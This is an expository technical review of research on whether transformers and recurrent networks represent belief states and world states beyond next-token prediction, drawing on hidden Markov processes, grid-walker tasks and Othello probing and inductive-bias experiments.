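Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland studied this problem in 1989 and 1991 using the embedded Reber grammar, a machine that contains two identical copies of a smaller one. An early letter sends the machine into one of the copies, and the same letter must reappear near the end of the string. In between, each state has a counterpart in the other copy with the same next-token distribution. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989) reports that the networks tended to lose the early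 letter when the letters in between did not depend on it, but could retain it if the two copies differed even slightly in their statistics.

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings and looked for a simple map from the networks' hidden states to the states of the smallest automaton. The map they found sent hidden states to small groups of automaton states, which they call "superstates", rather than to individual states.

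A transformer can look up the early letter again with attention, so whether it keeps the twins apart is a matter for experiment.

### One step of belief updating

Most of these experiments use hidden Markov models, so they concern belief states. Shai and colleagues illustrate the updating rule with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin toss between the two. Its states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after what they emit. An observer who has seen nothing gives each state probability 1/3. Suppose that a 0 arrives:

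| State before | Belief | Probability of emitting 0 | Product | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | $S_1$ |
| $S_1$ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| $S_R$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | $S_0$ |

The products add up to 1/2, the probability the observer gave to a 0. Dividing each product by 1/2 gives the new belief, 2/3 for $S_1$ and 1/3 for $S_0$. If the next token is a 1, it can't have come from $S_0$, so the machine must have been in $S_1$ and is now in $S_R$.

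The current belief and the next token always determine the next belief. The belief states therefore form a machine of their own, which is deterministic in the automata-theory sense even if the original one isn't. Here it has seven states, and three of them are next-token equivalent:

| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Probability of 0 next | Probability of 00 next |
|---|---|---|---|
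| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shai and colleagues predicted that transformers would represent these belief states, and would keep apart those that differ only in their later futures.

### The Mess3 fractal

The first experiment used Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens. In the version used, the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a token. The token matching the state it is now in has probability 0.85, and each of the other two has probability 0.075.

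We number the states and tokens 0, 1 and 2. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees a 0 updates them to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is a 1, they become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Each such set of probabilities, or belief, is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every token maps the triangle into a smaller region, and the next token maps that region into a still smaller one, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

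Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 64 on Mess3 sequences of ten tokens. They fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the map's output closely resembled the fractal.

The fractal emerged gradually during training as the linear map's error fell. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the remaining 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the fitted map send every activation to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

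However, Mess3 has no pairs like A and B. Its transition probabilities imply a simple relation between the observer's belief $b_i$ in state $i$ and the probability $p_i$ that token $i$ comes next:

$$p_i = 0.114 + 0.659\, b_i$$

The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal. The unembedding works with logarithms of these probabilities, so a linear fit to the beliefs isn't guaranteed. But any network that predicts Mess3 well must have something close to this fractal in its last layer, whether or not it represents anything beyond the next token.

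### Belief states with the same next token

The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), was a real test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. It has five hidden states:

| State | Next token | Next two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a triple | 0 or 1 | 00, 01, 10 or 11 |
| First bit was 0 | 0 or 1 | 00 or 11 |
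| First bit was 1 | 0 or 1 | 01 or 10 |
| Third bit will be 0 | 0 | 00 or 01 |
| Third bit will be 1 | 1 | 10 or 11 |

The options in each cell are equally likely. The first three states have the same next-token distribution but different distributions over longer continuations. An observer must also work out where the triples begin, which gives 36 belief states in total, many with the same next-token distribution.

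The linear map failed on every individual layer, including the last. It succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers at a position into one long vector. Pairwise distances between belief states in the transformer's representation matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Distances between the next-token distributions gave only 0.31.

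These figures show that the joined layers contain distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. They are weaker evidence about how the activations are arranged, because the distances are apparently between outputs of the linear map. Shai and colleagues fitted that map to the true beliefs, so its outputs will have the right distances whenever the fit is good, even if the original activations vary mostly along other directions.

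The joined vector also gives the regression a lot of room to overfit. The process allows only 1,046 sequences of up to ten tokens, and four layers of width 64 supply 256 numbers for each. Shai and colleagues describe cross-validation for Mess3 but not for RRXOR. They did find that the RRXOR fit improved as the network's predictions improved, which would not happen if the fit were due to chance alone. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the final fit comes from training.

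The failure at single layers is consistent with the idea that late layers discard information not needed to predict the next token. It doesn't prove that belief states share a code there, since a linear map can miss information that is present. For recurrent networks, it follows from a theorem in computational mechanics that optimal prediction requires the hidden state to contain everything relevant to the whole future. Shai and colleagues conjecture that in a transformer the same requirement applies to all the layers at a position taken together.

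Even if the conjecture is true, the information need not be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand in 2024, which predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So the task doesn't require a linear representation, although training tends to produce one.

### Why beliefs look different after attention

An observer updates her belief one token at a time, which a transformer layer can't do. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what attention does instead in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention but before the MLP, the activations form a fractal that clearly differs from the fractal of the true beliefs.

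Piotrowski and colleagues propose that attention starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each token:

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[ \Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d) \right]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. For example, take a version of Mess3 in which the machine moves to each other state with probability 0.15 and emits its own state's token with probability 0.6. Suppose the tokens are 0 and then 1:

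| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for the latest token, 1 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Correction for the earlier token, 0 | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Sum | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Correct belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The earlier token's correction is smaller because the machine may have changed state since then. Each step multiplies the correction by $1 - 3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state. With $x = 0.15$, the factor is 0.55.

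The trained networks matched this account closely. The match was best when the machine emitted its own state's token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range. The attention weights shrank by the predicted factor and barely depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that attention added to the residual stream pointed in three directions, one per token, like the corners of the triangle. The MLP then bent the result into approximately the correct fractal.

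If $x$ is above 1/3, the factor $1 - 3x$ is negative. The machine is then less likely to stay in its state than to move to any particular other one, so a token is evidence against its own state one step later and for it two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce these alternating signs. Networks with a single head had an incomplete belief geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, one handled the even distances and the other the odd ones. A network with too few heads can therefore blur belief states even when those states give different next-token predictions.

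The sum is also limited on RRXOR, because no single earlier token in that process changes the probability of the next one. Each correction, and any sum of corrections, therefore leaves the next-token prediction at one half. All of the network's success on RRXOR must come from nonlinear steps that combine several tokens. That may be part of why its beliefs are spread over several layers, although Piotrowski and colleagues did not study RRXOR.

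### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (Brenner, Knösche and Scherf, 2026) uses obstacles to give different states identical next-token predictions. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, takes 20 steps up, down, left or right, and must finish at a given place. All paths that obey the rules are equally likely. Transformers with one or two layers learned to predict the next step from up to eight earlier ones.

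The task had three versions. In the first, the walker has to return to the start. In the second, it has to finish four cells to the left or right of the start, each with probability 1/2. In the third, it has to return to the start but can't enter the cells one and three places away on either side.

These obstacles block both sideways moves at the start and at the cells two places to its left and right, so the walker goes up or down with equal probability from all three. The three positions are therefore next-token equivalent, but the probabilities for the step after that differ. If the walker goes up from the start, left and right are then equally likely. If it goes up from the cell on the right, left is more likely than right, because the walker has to get back.

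In all three versions, the walker's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and the number of steps so far, $t$, determine the probability of every continuation. The first attention layer computes these quantities by averaging over the steps so far with nearly equal weights. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so opposite steps cancel. For the steps right, right and up, the average is 2/3 of a step to the right and 1/3 of a step up, or $(x/t, y/t)$. Averaging the vectors that encode each token's position gives a signal roughly proportional to $\log t$.

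The averaging discards the order of the steps, so two walks that reach the same cell at the same time get nearly the same vector. These walks are future-equivalent, which means the order of their steps would not help predict later tokens.

To check how much of the activations this explains, Brenner and colleagues fitted linear maps between the activations and the three quantities $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$. They tested the fit on combinations of position and time that they had left out. The table gives the range of $R^2$ over 12 networks for each version:

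| Version | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Return to start | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Two possible endpoints | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Obstacles | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

The activations after attention were also similar across the three versions. Brenner and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two sets of activations have the same shape apart from rotation and scale. CKA was 0.95 to 0.97 between well-trained networks for different versions. The one-layer networks for the obstacle version were less similar to the others, with CKA of at least 0.72. After the MLP, the similarity between versions dropped sharply. For example, CKA between the return-to-start networks and the one-layer obstacle networks fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

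By the end of the network, a linear map could recover the next-step log-probabilities almost perfectly. This is expected, because the unembedding has to compute them with a linear map.

The networks appear to keep the three equivalent positions apart after attention, then shift towards representing the next step in later layers. But Brenner and colleagues infer the separation from the overall fit, and did not report distances between the three positions or swap activations among them. The low fit after the MLP also does not prove that the positions have merged, since a nonlinear transformation can ruin a linear fit without making any two points coincide.

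In the one-layer networks, the separation can't help with later predictions, because later positions read only the embeddings of the individual steps. The network needs the walker's coordinates to predict the next step in most of the grid, and the same averaging also produces them in the three cells where they don't affect the prediction. Brenner and colleagues similarly see the unneeded detail as a small by-product of a computation that takes attention little compute. Separation between next-token equivalent states therefore doesn't always mean that a network uses it to predict later tokens.

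A recurrent network's hidden state does have to carry information for predictions beyond the next one. If it were the same in the start cell and the cell to the right, the network would get the step after next wrong in at least one of them. Brenner and colleagues trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. Nearly all predicted about as well as possible, and only the smallest networks on the obstacle version fell measurably short. Linear maps could recover both the coordinates and the next-step prediction from the networks' hidden states.

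The recurrent networks had no separate stage for the coordinates. The three quantities explained 48% to 79% of the variance in their hidden states, compared with 86% to 99% in the transformers after attention. The next-step log-probabilities explained 91% in the return-to-start version and 13% in the obstacle version. So the networks that most depend on keeping the positions apart represented them less cleanly, mixed with other information. How neatly a linear fit separates two states is a poor measure of how much a network depends on the difference between them.

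### Beliefs about several things at once

If a process has several parts, two of its states can agree on one part and differ on another. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the tokens exchanged by two machines they call "agents". Each agent reads the other's last token, updates its own hidden state and emits a token in reply.

An observer who sees all the tokens can track the two machines separately. Suppose she assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the first machine's two states, and 0.6 and 0.4 to the second's. Multiplying them gives the four joint probabilities, 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the joint belief starts as such a product, it remains one. A network can therefore store the two beliefs separately without losing information.

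The saving grows quickly with the number of machines. In one experiment, up to five machines passed messages around a ring. A general belief about $N$ of them has $9^N - 1$ dimensions, while separate beliefs have $8N$. For five machines, that is 59,048 compared with 40. The networks used about as many dimensions as separate beliefs require. With three or more machines, the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the last layer was within one of the number for the separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five machines. (Such counts can miss features that a network stores in overlapping directions.)

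In a network of this kind, two joint states that differ only in the second machine have the same vector in one part of the activation space and different vectors in another. A clustering algorithm might put them in the same cluster or in different ones, depending on which part has more variance.

Shai and colleagues showed that beliefs are present in the activations, but not that the network uses them. Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether it does, using a pair of machines whose beliefs they could read from the last layer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. They replaced the belief about one machine with the belief from a different token sequence and left the belief about the other machine unchanged. The output moved about 98% of the way to the next-token distribution that an ideal observer with the new belief would give. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. The method did not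 work well for every process they tried.

Ehrlich and colleagues measured the effect on the next token, so their test can't detect whether a network uses a distinction that affects only later tokens.

The distinctions an observer needs to make also depend on which tokens she can see. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues removed one machine's tokens from the training data. An ideal observer's beliefs then no longer split into separate parts, and representing them took about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers also needed more components, 27 on average instead of 16. Predicting the simpler output required more distinctions, even though the process had not changed.

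Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, asked whether a network can apply belief updating to cases it hasn't seen. Their data consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a cause, which is plus or minus, and the other two show effects that each match the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one plus effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is plus, and two make them 16 to 1. A plus effect and a minus effect cancel out in either order.

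There were three such sets of tokens, with matching probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one set, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects. Across 45 networks with about 4,000 parameters each, the error on these unseen cases was about ten times the overall error, but far below a random baseline's. Changing the internal evidence also shifted the predictions as Bayes' rule implies. Networks of this size can therefore learn a rule for combining evidence that carries over to new tokens, as well as a list of beliefs for familiar sequences.

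### A distinction that never matters

RRXOR beliefs and grid positions with the same next-token distribution have different futures. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tested a pair of states that no later output ever distinguishes. The task takes four numbers from 0 to 15, and the answer depends on two intermediate states:

$$z_2 = (a + b + c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5 z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8$$

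The inputs 3, 4, 2 and 1 give $z_2 = 9$, then $z_3 = 14$ and the answer 6. If $z_2$ were 1 instead, $z_3$ would be 6 and the answer would still be 6. Two values of $z_2$ that differ by 8 give the same answer whatever $d$ is. Since nothing follows the answer, the two values are future-equivalent, like C and C' in the five-state machine.

Belay trained three four-layer transformers on the answers alone, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. He then trained linear probes on one of the networks, at five token positions after each of the four layers:

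| What the probe had to find | Best accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two equivalent values $z_2$ has | 50.4% | 50% |
| $z_2$ modulo 8, which affects the answer | 45.5% | 12.5% |
| The full value of $z_2$ | 23.8% | 6.25% |

The first row suggests that the network doesn't distinguish the two values, but the second row weakens that conclusion, because the probes also recovered $z_2$ poorly, and $z_2$ seems necessary for the answer. The network may encode $z_2$ in a form that a linear probe can't read. It may also never compute $z_2$, since the answer equals $(5a + 5b + 5c + d) \bmod 8$ and a network can combine the four inputs in any order. Belay cautions that the result covers one network and one type of probe, and does not show that the information is absent.

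Even so, the result contrasts with the grid walkers. Averaging the steps locates the walker in every cell, including those where the location has no effect on the next step. In Belay's task, determining which of the two equivalent values $z_2$ has would take extra computation, because it depends on whether each of the first three inputs is above 7 and on the carries from adding them. The network never needs this information to produce the answer. Networks may therefore keep an unnecessary distinction if their other computations already produce it, but never form one that would require a separate computation.

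A small change to Belay's task would test this more directly. If the network had to output one more token after the answer, indicating whether $z_3$ is above 7, the two values of $z_2$ would still lead to the same answer but to different tokens after it. The distinction would then be useful for prediction, though the network could still compute it from the inputs after giving the answer.

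## Do models treat states with the same legal moves as one?

In a large finite-state machine, many states allow exactly the same next tokens. For example, two Othello boards can allow the same moves, and many street intersections allow the same turns. A network that merged such states at a given position could still make a legal move every time.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this kind of merging without examining the network's internals. In 2024, they compared the continuations that a model accepts from different states. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained models further on new tasks and checked which states got the same answers. They found that models treat states with the same legal moves as more alike than other states, though far from identical.

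### Comparing whole continuations

A small example from the 2025 paper illustrates both tests. An agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, called a lattice. The token L moves it left, R moves it right and S keeps it in place. L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three tokens, so they belong to one class of the next-token partition. In the training data, all legal tokens at a position are equally likely, so these three positions are also next-token equivalent.

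The continuation LL is legal from position 3 but not from position 2. The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* between 3 and 2 is the set of continuations that are legal from 3 and become illegal from 2 only at their last token. It includes LL, SLL and RLLL, but not LLS, which already becomes illegal from 2 at its second token.

Vafa and colleagues base their two tests on this boundary. The *sequence compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. The *sequence distinction* test uses histories that lead to different states and gives two scores. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts from the first state only. Precision is the share of differences in the model's behaviour that match real differences between the states. A model that treats positions 2 and 3 as one would accept LL after both or after neither, so its recall on LL would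 be zero.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. One set of training routes consisted of shortest paths, another of shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third of random walks.

| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
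| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, since no model was perfect. In the two models trained on shortest paths, a linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from the last layer, but the models' outputs missed more than three quarters of the continuations that distinguish two states.

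These failures mattered when routes had to change. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a possible route to the destination. Without these detours, the shortest-path model produced valid routes 99% of the time. That fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

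The random-walk model handled detours well even though it failed the compression test for half the states. Treating one state as several therefore seems to have done less harm here than treating several states as one. But random walks also contain many of the unusual situations that detours create, so the training data alone could explain the difference.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. They tested two versions of Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2023 to predict moves from earlier moves alone. The version trained on tournament games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When Vafa's team replaced one move in ten with another legal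 one, the tournament version completed 5% of games legally and the random-game version 97%. The random-game version's outputs therefore distinguish between boards, including boards with the same legal next moves but different legal moves later.

The third experiment tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. The state is the set of seatings that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Across the eight models tested, compression ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

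### The inductive bias probe

The 2024 tests cover the task a model was trained on, while the 2025 paper covers new tasks. One of the researchers explains the use of new tasks in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, saying that a model that had learnt something about the world would need to "adapt to any possible task".

The *inductive bias probe* measures how a model generalises from a few examples. For the lattice and Othello, it works as follows:

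1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 token sequences and label each one according to the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which means training it further to predict the labels.
4. Use the fine-tuned copy to predict labels for other sequences.
5. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples, and count how often pairs of sequences get the same prediction.

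Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is high if sequences that lead to one state get the same prediction. On the lattice, RR and RSR both lead to position 3. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is high if sequences that lead to different states often get different predictions. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (A sentence in their appendix gives the opposite scale, apparently by mistake.)

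Neither score means much alone, because a model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, while one that guesses at random has the reverse.

### The transformer's scores

Before fine-tuning, the transformer's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and 99.9% in Othello. The table compares the transformer with a baseline that went through the same fine-tuning but started from random weights.

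| Transformer | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained before fine-tuning | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on next tokens | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The scores are easier to compare as the share of pairs that get different predictions. For sequences in the same state, this share should be 0%. For different states it should be 50%, because two random labels differ half of the time. The paper doesn't give the formula for its rescaling, but if it is linear, the scores correspond to the following percentages:

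| Pairs with different predictions | Ideal | Lattice, untrained | Lattice, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state | 0% | 37% | 26% | 15% | 15% |
| Different states | 50% | 37% | 34% | 42% | 31% |

On the lattice, the untrained network's outputs differ equally often for both kinds of pair, so it generalises without regard to position. Training on next tokens creates a modest gap between the two rates. An LSTM does much better, with an R-IB of 0.782 and a D-IB of 0.921, and the transformer is consistently the weakest of the five architectures.

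In Othello, a transformer trained on next tokens was no more consistent than an untrained one in how it treated sequences that lead to the same board, and it distinguished different boards less often.

Vafa and colleagues also varied the length of the lattice from two to five positions. Scores were high for short lattices and dropped as positions were added. This pattern would be expected if models merge positions with the same legal moves, because each position in a lattice of two or three has a different set of legal moves. But longer lattices are also harder to track, which could also explain the drop.

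### Same legal moves, different states

Vafa and colleagues tested this explanation directly by splitting D-IB in two. One part covers pairs of different states with the same legal next tokens, such as positions 2 and 3. The other covers pairs with different legal next tokens, such as positions 1 and 2. A lower score for the first part would mean that models treat states with the same legal next tokens as more alike.

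| Model | Lattice, same tokens | Lattice, different tokens | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

The RNN is a simple recurrent network. Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, which also carry a running state from token to token.

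The first score is lower in every case, and Vafa and colleagues report that all the gaps are statistically significant. The transformer's gap on the lattice is 0.084, with a standard error of 0.037 on each score, and is the weakest after the LSTM's. Its gap in Othello is twice as large.

No model treats the states in a class as a single state. A model that did so would score 0 in the "same" columns, but the transformer scores 0.626 and 0.458. With the same conversion as before, the transformer's predictions on the lattice differ for 26% of pairs in the same position, 31% of pairs in different positions with the same legal tokens, and 36% of the remaining pairs. For Othello, the figures are 15%, 23% and 31%.

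Distance could explain part of the lattice result. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal tokens average 2.3 steps. A model that just confused nearby positions would therefore also show a gap. Comparing only adjacent pairs, such as 2 and 3 against 1 and 2, would remove this difference in distance. Scores for untrained networks would also help, but the table has none.

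In Othello, merging boards with the same legal moves can't be the main reason for the low D-IB. The transformer scores 0.624 overall and 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves. The scores can be this close only if at most about 1% of the pairs have the same legal moves, so even separating those boards perfectly would hardly have changed the overall score. On the lattice, about 40% of the pairs have the same legal tokens.

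### How the Othello test works, and what it leaves out

Two random Othello games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a model that only recognised reordered moves would appear to recognise boards. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues chose one board that occurs often after ten moves, and used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. They also included every partial opening, for a total of 2,100 sequences.

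This precaution works only for complete openings, which make up a tenth of the sequences. Partial openings can contain different moves, so a model can often separate them without working out which discs have flipped. The test also covers only the first ten moves of a game that can last sixty.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, so they don't measure a fixed property of the model. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853.

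When there are many more states than examples, D-IB also penalises what seems a reasonable way to generalise. A model that has a perfect internal copy of the board and fits the labels with a smooth function of the squares will often give the same prediction for two boards that differ by one disc, especially if it saw neither during fine-tuning. This lowers D-IB, which treats all different boards as equally different. The general version of the probe can allow for smoothness by restricting which functions of the state count as possible, but the Othello version allows any labelling.

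### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict moves in a million games and fine-tuned it to predict the board after each sequence of moves. The predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards. This result is for Mamba, so it isn't direct evidence about transformers.

They conclude that the model recovers "enough of" the board to calculate its legal moves. But many discs don't affect which moves are legal, so even a random error will often leave the legal moves unchanged. A control that changes the same number of squares at random would show whether the model's errors leave the legal moves unchanged more often than random errors do.

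Other tasks suggest that training on moves does give transformers useful information about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer trained on moves and one that started from random weights to predict three properties of the board. The transformer trained on moves was more accurate at predicting whether the board has more black or white discs (95.6% vs. 75.4%), whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half (96.5% vs. 85.5%), and whether black has more discs along the edge (99.6% vs. 96.7%). However, the transformer that started from random weights had separated boards better in the inductive bias probe.

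The paper uses these tasks to argue that models with a better inductive bias transfer better to new tasks. It combines the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports the size of the ratio's correlation with performance but not its sign. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten models, the correlations with accuracy are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, nearly the same sizes as in the paper, so models with higher ratios tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, but the sign is still negative among the five trained models alone. These results don't support using the ratio to predict which model will transfer well.

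### Reading the board from activations

Research on Othello-GPT's activations suggests that the model represents the board more fully. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) summarises the early results. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on a randomly initialised one. Linear probes performed close to chance until 2023, when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels from colours to "mine", "yours" and "empty". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that, under these labels, a black disc counts as the current player's on odd-numbered moves and the opponent's on even-numbered ones.

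*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then calculates the legal moves from it. The board is easiest to read in the middle of the network. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for instance, uses the residual stream after layer 5 of 8 because probes are highly accurate there.

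Part of this accuracy could come from the input itself, because the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe accuracy with a floor, the accuracy possible from simple inputs alone, and a ceiling, the accuracy possible from the full input. Garg revisited four well-known probing studies, including the one on Othello, and found that some of their claims hold up against a floor calculated from the input text alone, while the text largely explains others. The error rates above suggest that training added a lot in Othello-GPT, since the nonlinear probe made about 15 times as many errors on the randomly initialised network as on the trained one.

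With an error rate of 1.7% per square, the nonlinear probe could still get many boards wrong. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, it would get the entire board right only about a third of the time ($0.983^{64}$). The errors could be concentrated on squares that don't affect the next move.

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for linear maps between the models' final-layer activations. After mapping, the similarity between models ranged from 73% to 97% on random games, which they regard as strong evidence that the models learn the board. But the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Two models that grouped boards by legal moves would also have similar activations, whether or not they represented the rest of the board.

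In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether networks use the board that probes find. They trained transformers on Othello and variants with different rules, and linear probes could read the board in every game. They then edited the activations so that a square appeared to have changed owner or become empty. The predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the edited board.

If a square doesn't affect which moves are legal next, such an edit can't show whether the network uses it. When two boards allow the same moves, even a perfect network should make the same next prediction after one is swapped for the other, so the experiment can't show whether the network uses the difference between them.

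Chawla and colleagues found that a network largely dropped information about a board it rarely needed. They trained the network on equal numbers of games from ordinary Othello and a variant in which enclosed discs disappear. Some sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. After about 12 moves, such a sequence almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, because fewer than one in 20 million random games of the variant would still be legal in both. On these sequences, a probe at layer 5 read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%.

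With another variant, in which sequences often remain legal in both games for many moves, the network kept information about both boards. The more likely a square was to differ between the two games, the more differently the network represented it in each. By layer 8, that likelihood explained 95% of the variation between squares. Each model was trained only once, so the exact figures may vary between runs.

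### Why the results can both be right

The two lines of research measure different things. A probe trained on thousands of examples can find the board even if it is a small part of the activations. In the inductive bias probe, the model is trained on only 100 examples and can fit them with any feature that happens to work, such as the latest move, the number of discs or the set of legal moves. A network can therefore represent the board and still generalise from another feature.

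Vafa and colleagues also point out that an ordinary probe's result depends on how the researcher labels the state, as shown by the switch from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two states are the same, so relabelling the squares doesn't affect them.

The layer may matter too. Probes recover the board most accurately from the middle layers, while fine-tuning for new labels uses the output from the end of the network. If the later layers shift from representing the board to representing the legal moves, as the grid-walker networks shifted from coordinates to the next step, the legal moves would be easiest to use after a small amount of fine-tuning. With more data, training could adjust the earlier layers to make better use of the board. This would fit the good results on counting discs, but nobody seems to have tested it.

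The studies also use different networks. Most probing work uses Othello-GPT, which has 8 layers and a width of 512. The transformer in the inductive bias experiments has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the wrongly reconstructed boards come from Mamba. Applying all three methods to one network would rule out differences in architecture and training.

### Responses to the inductive bias probe

There seems to be no published criticism of R-IB and D-IB themselves. The closest response concerns another experiment in the 2025 paper, on planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted orbits very accurately, then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. The formulas that best described its force predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

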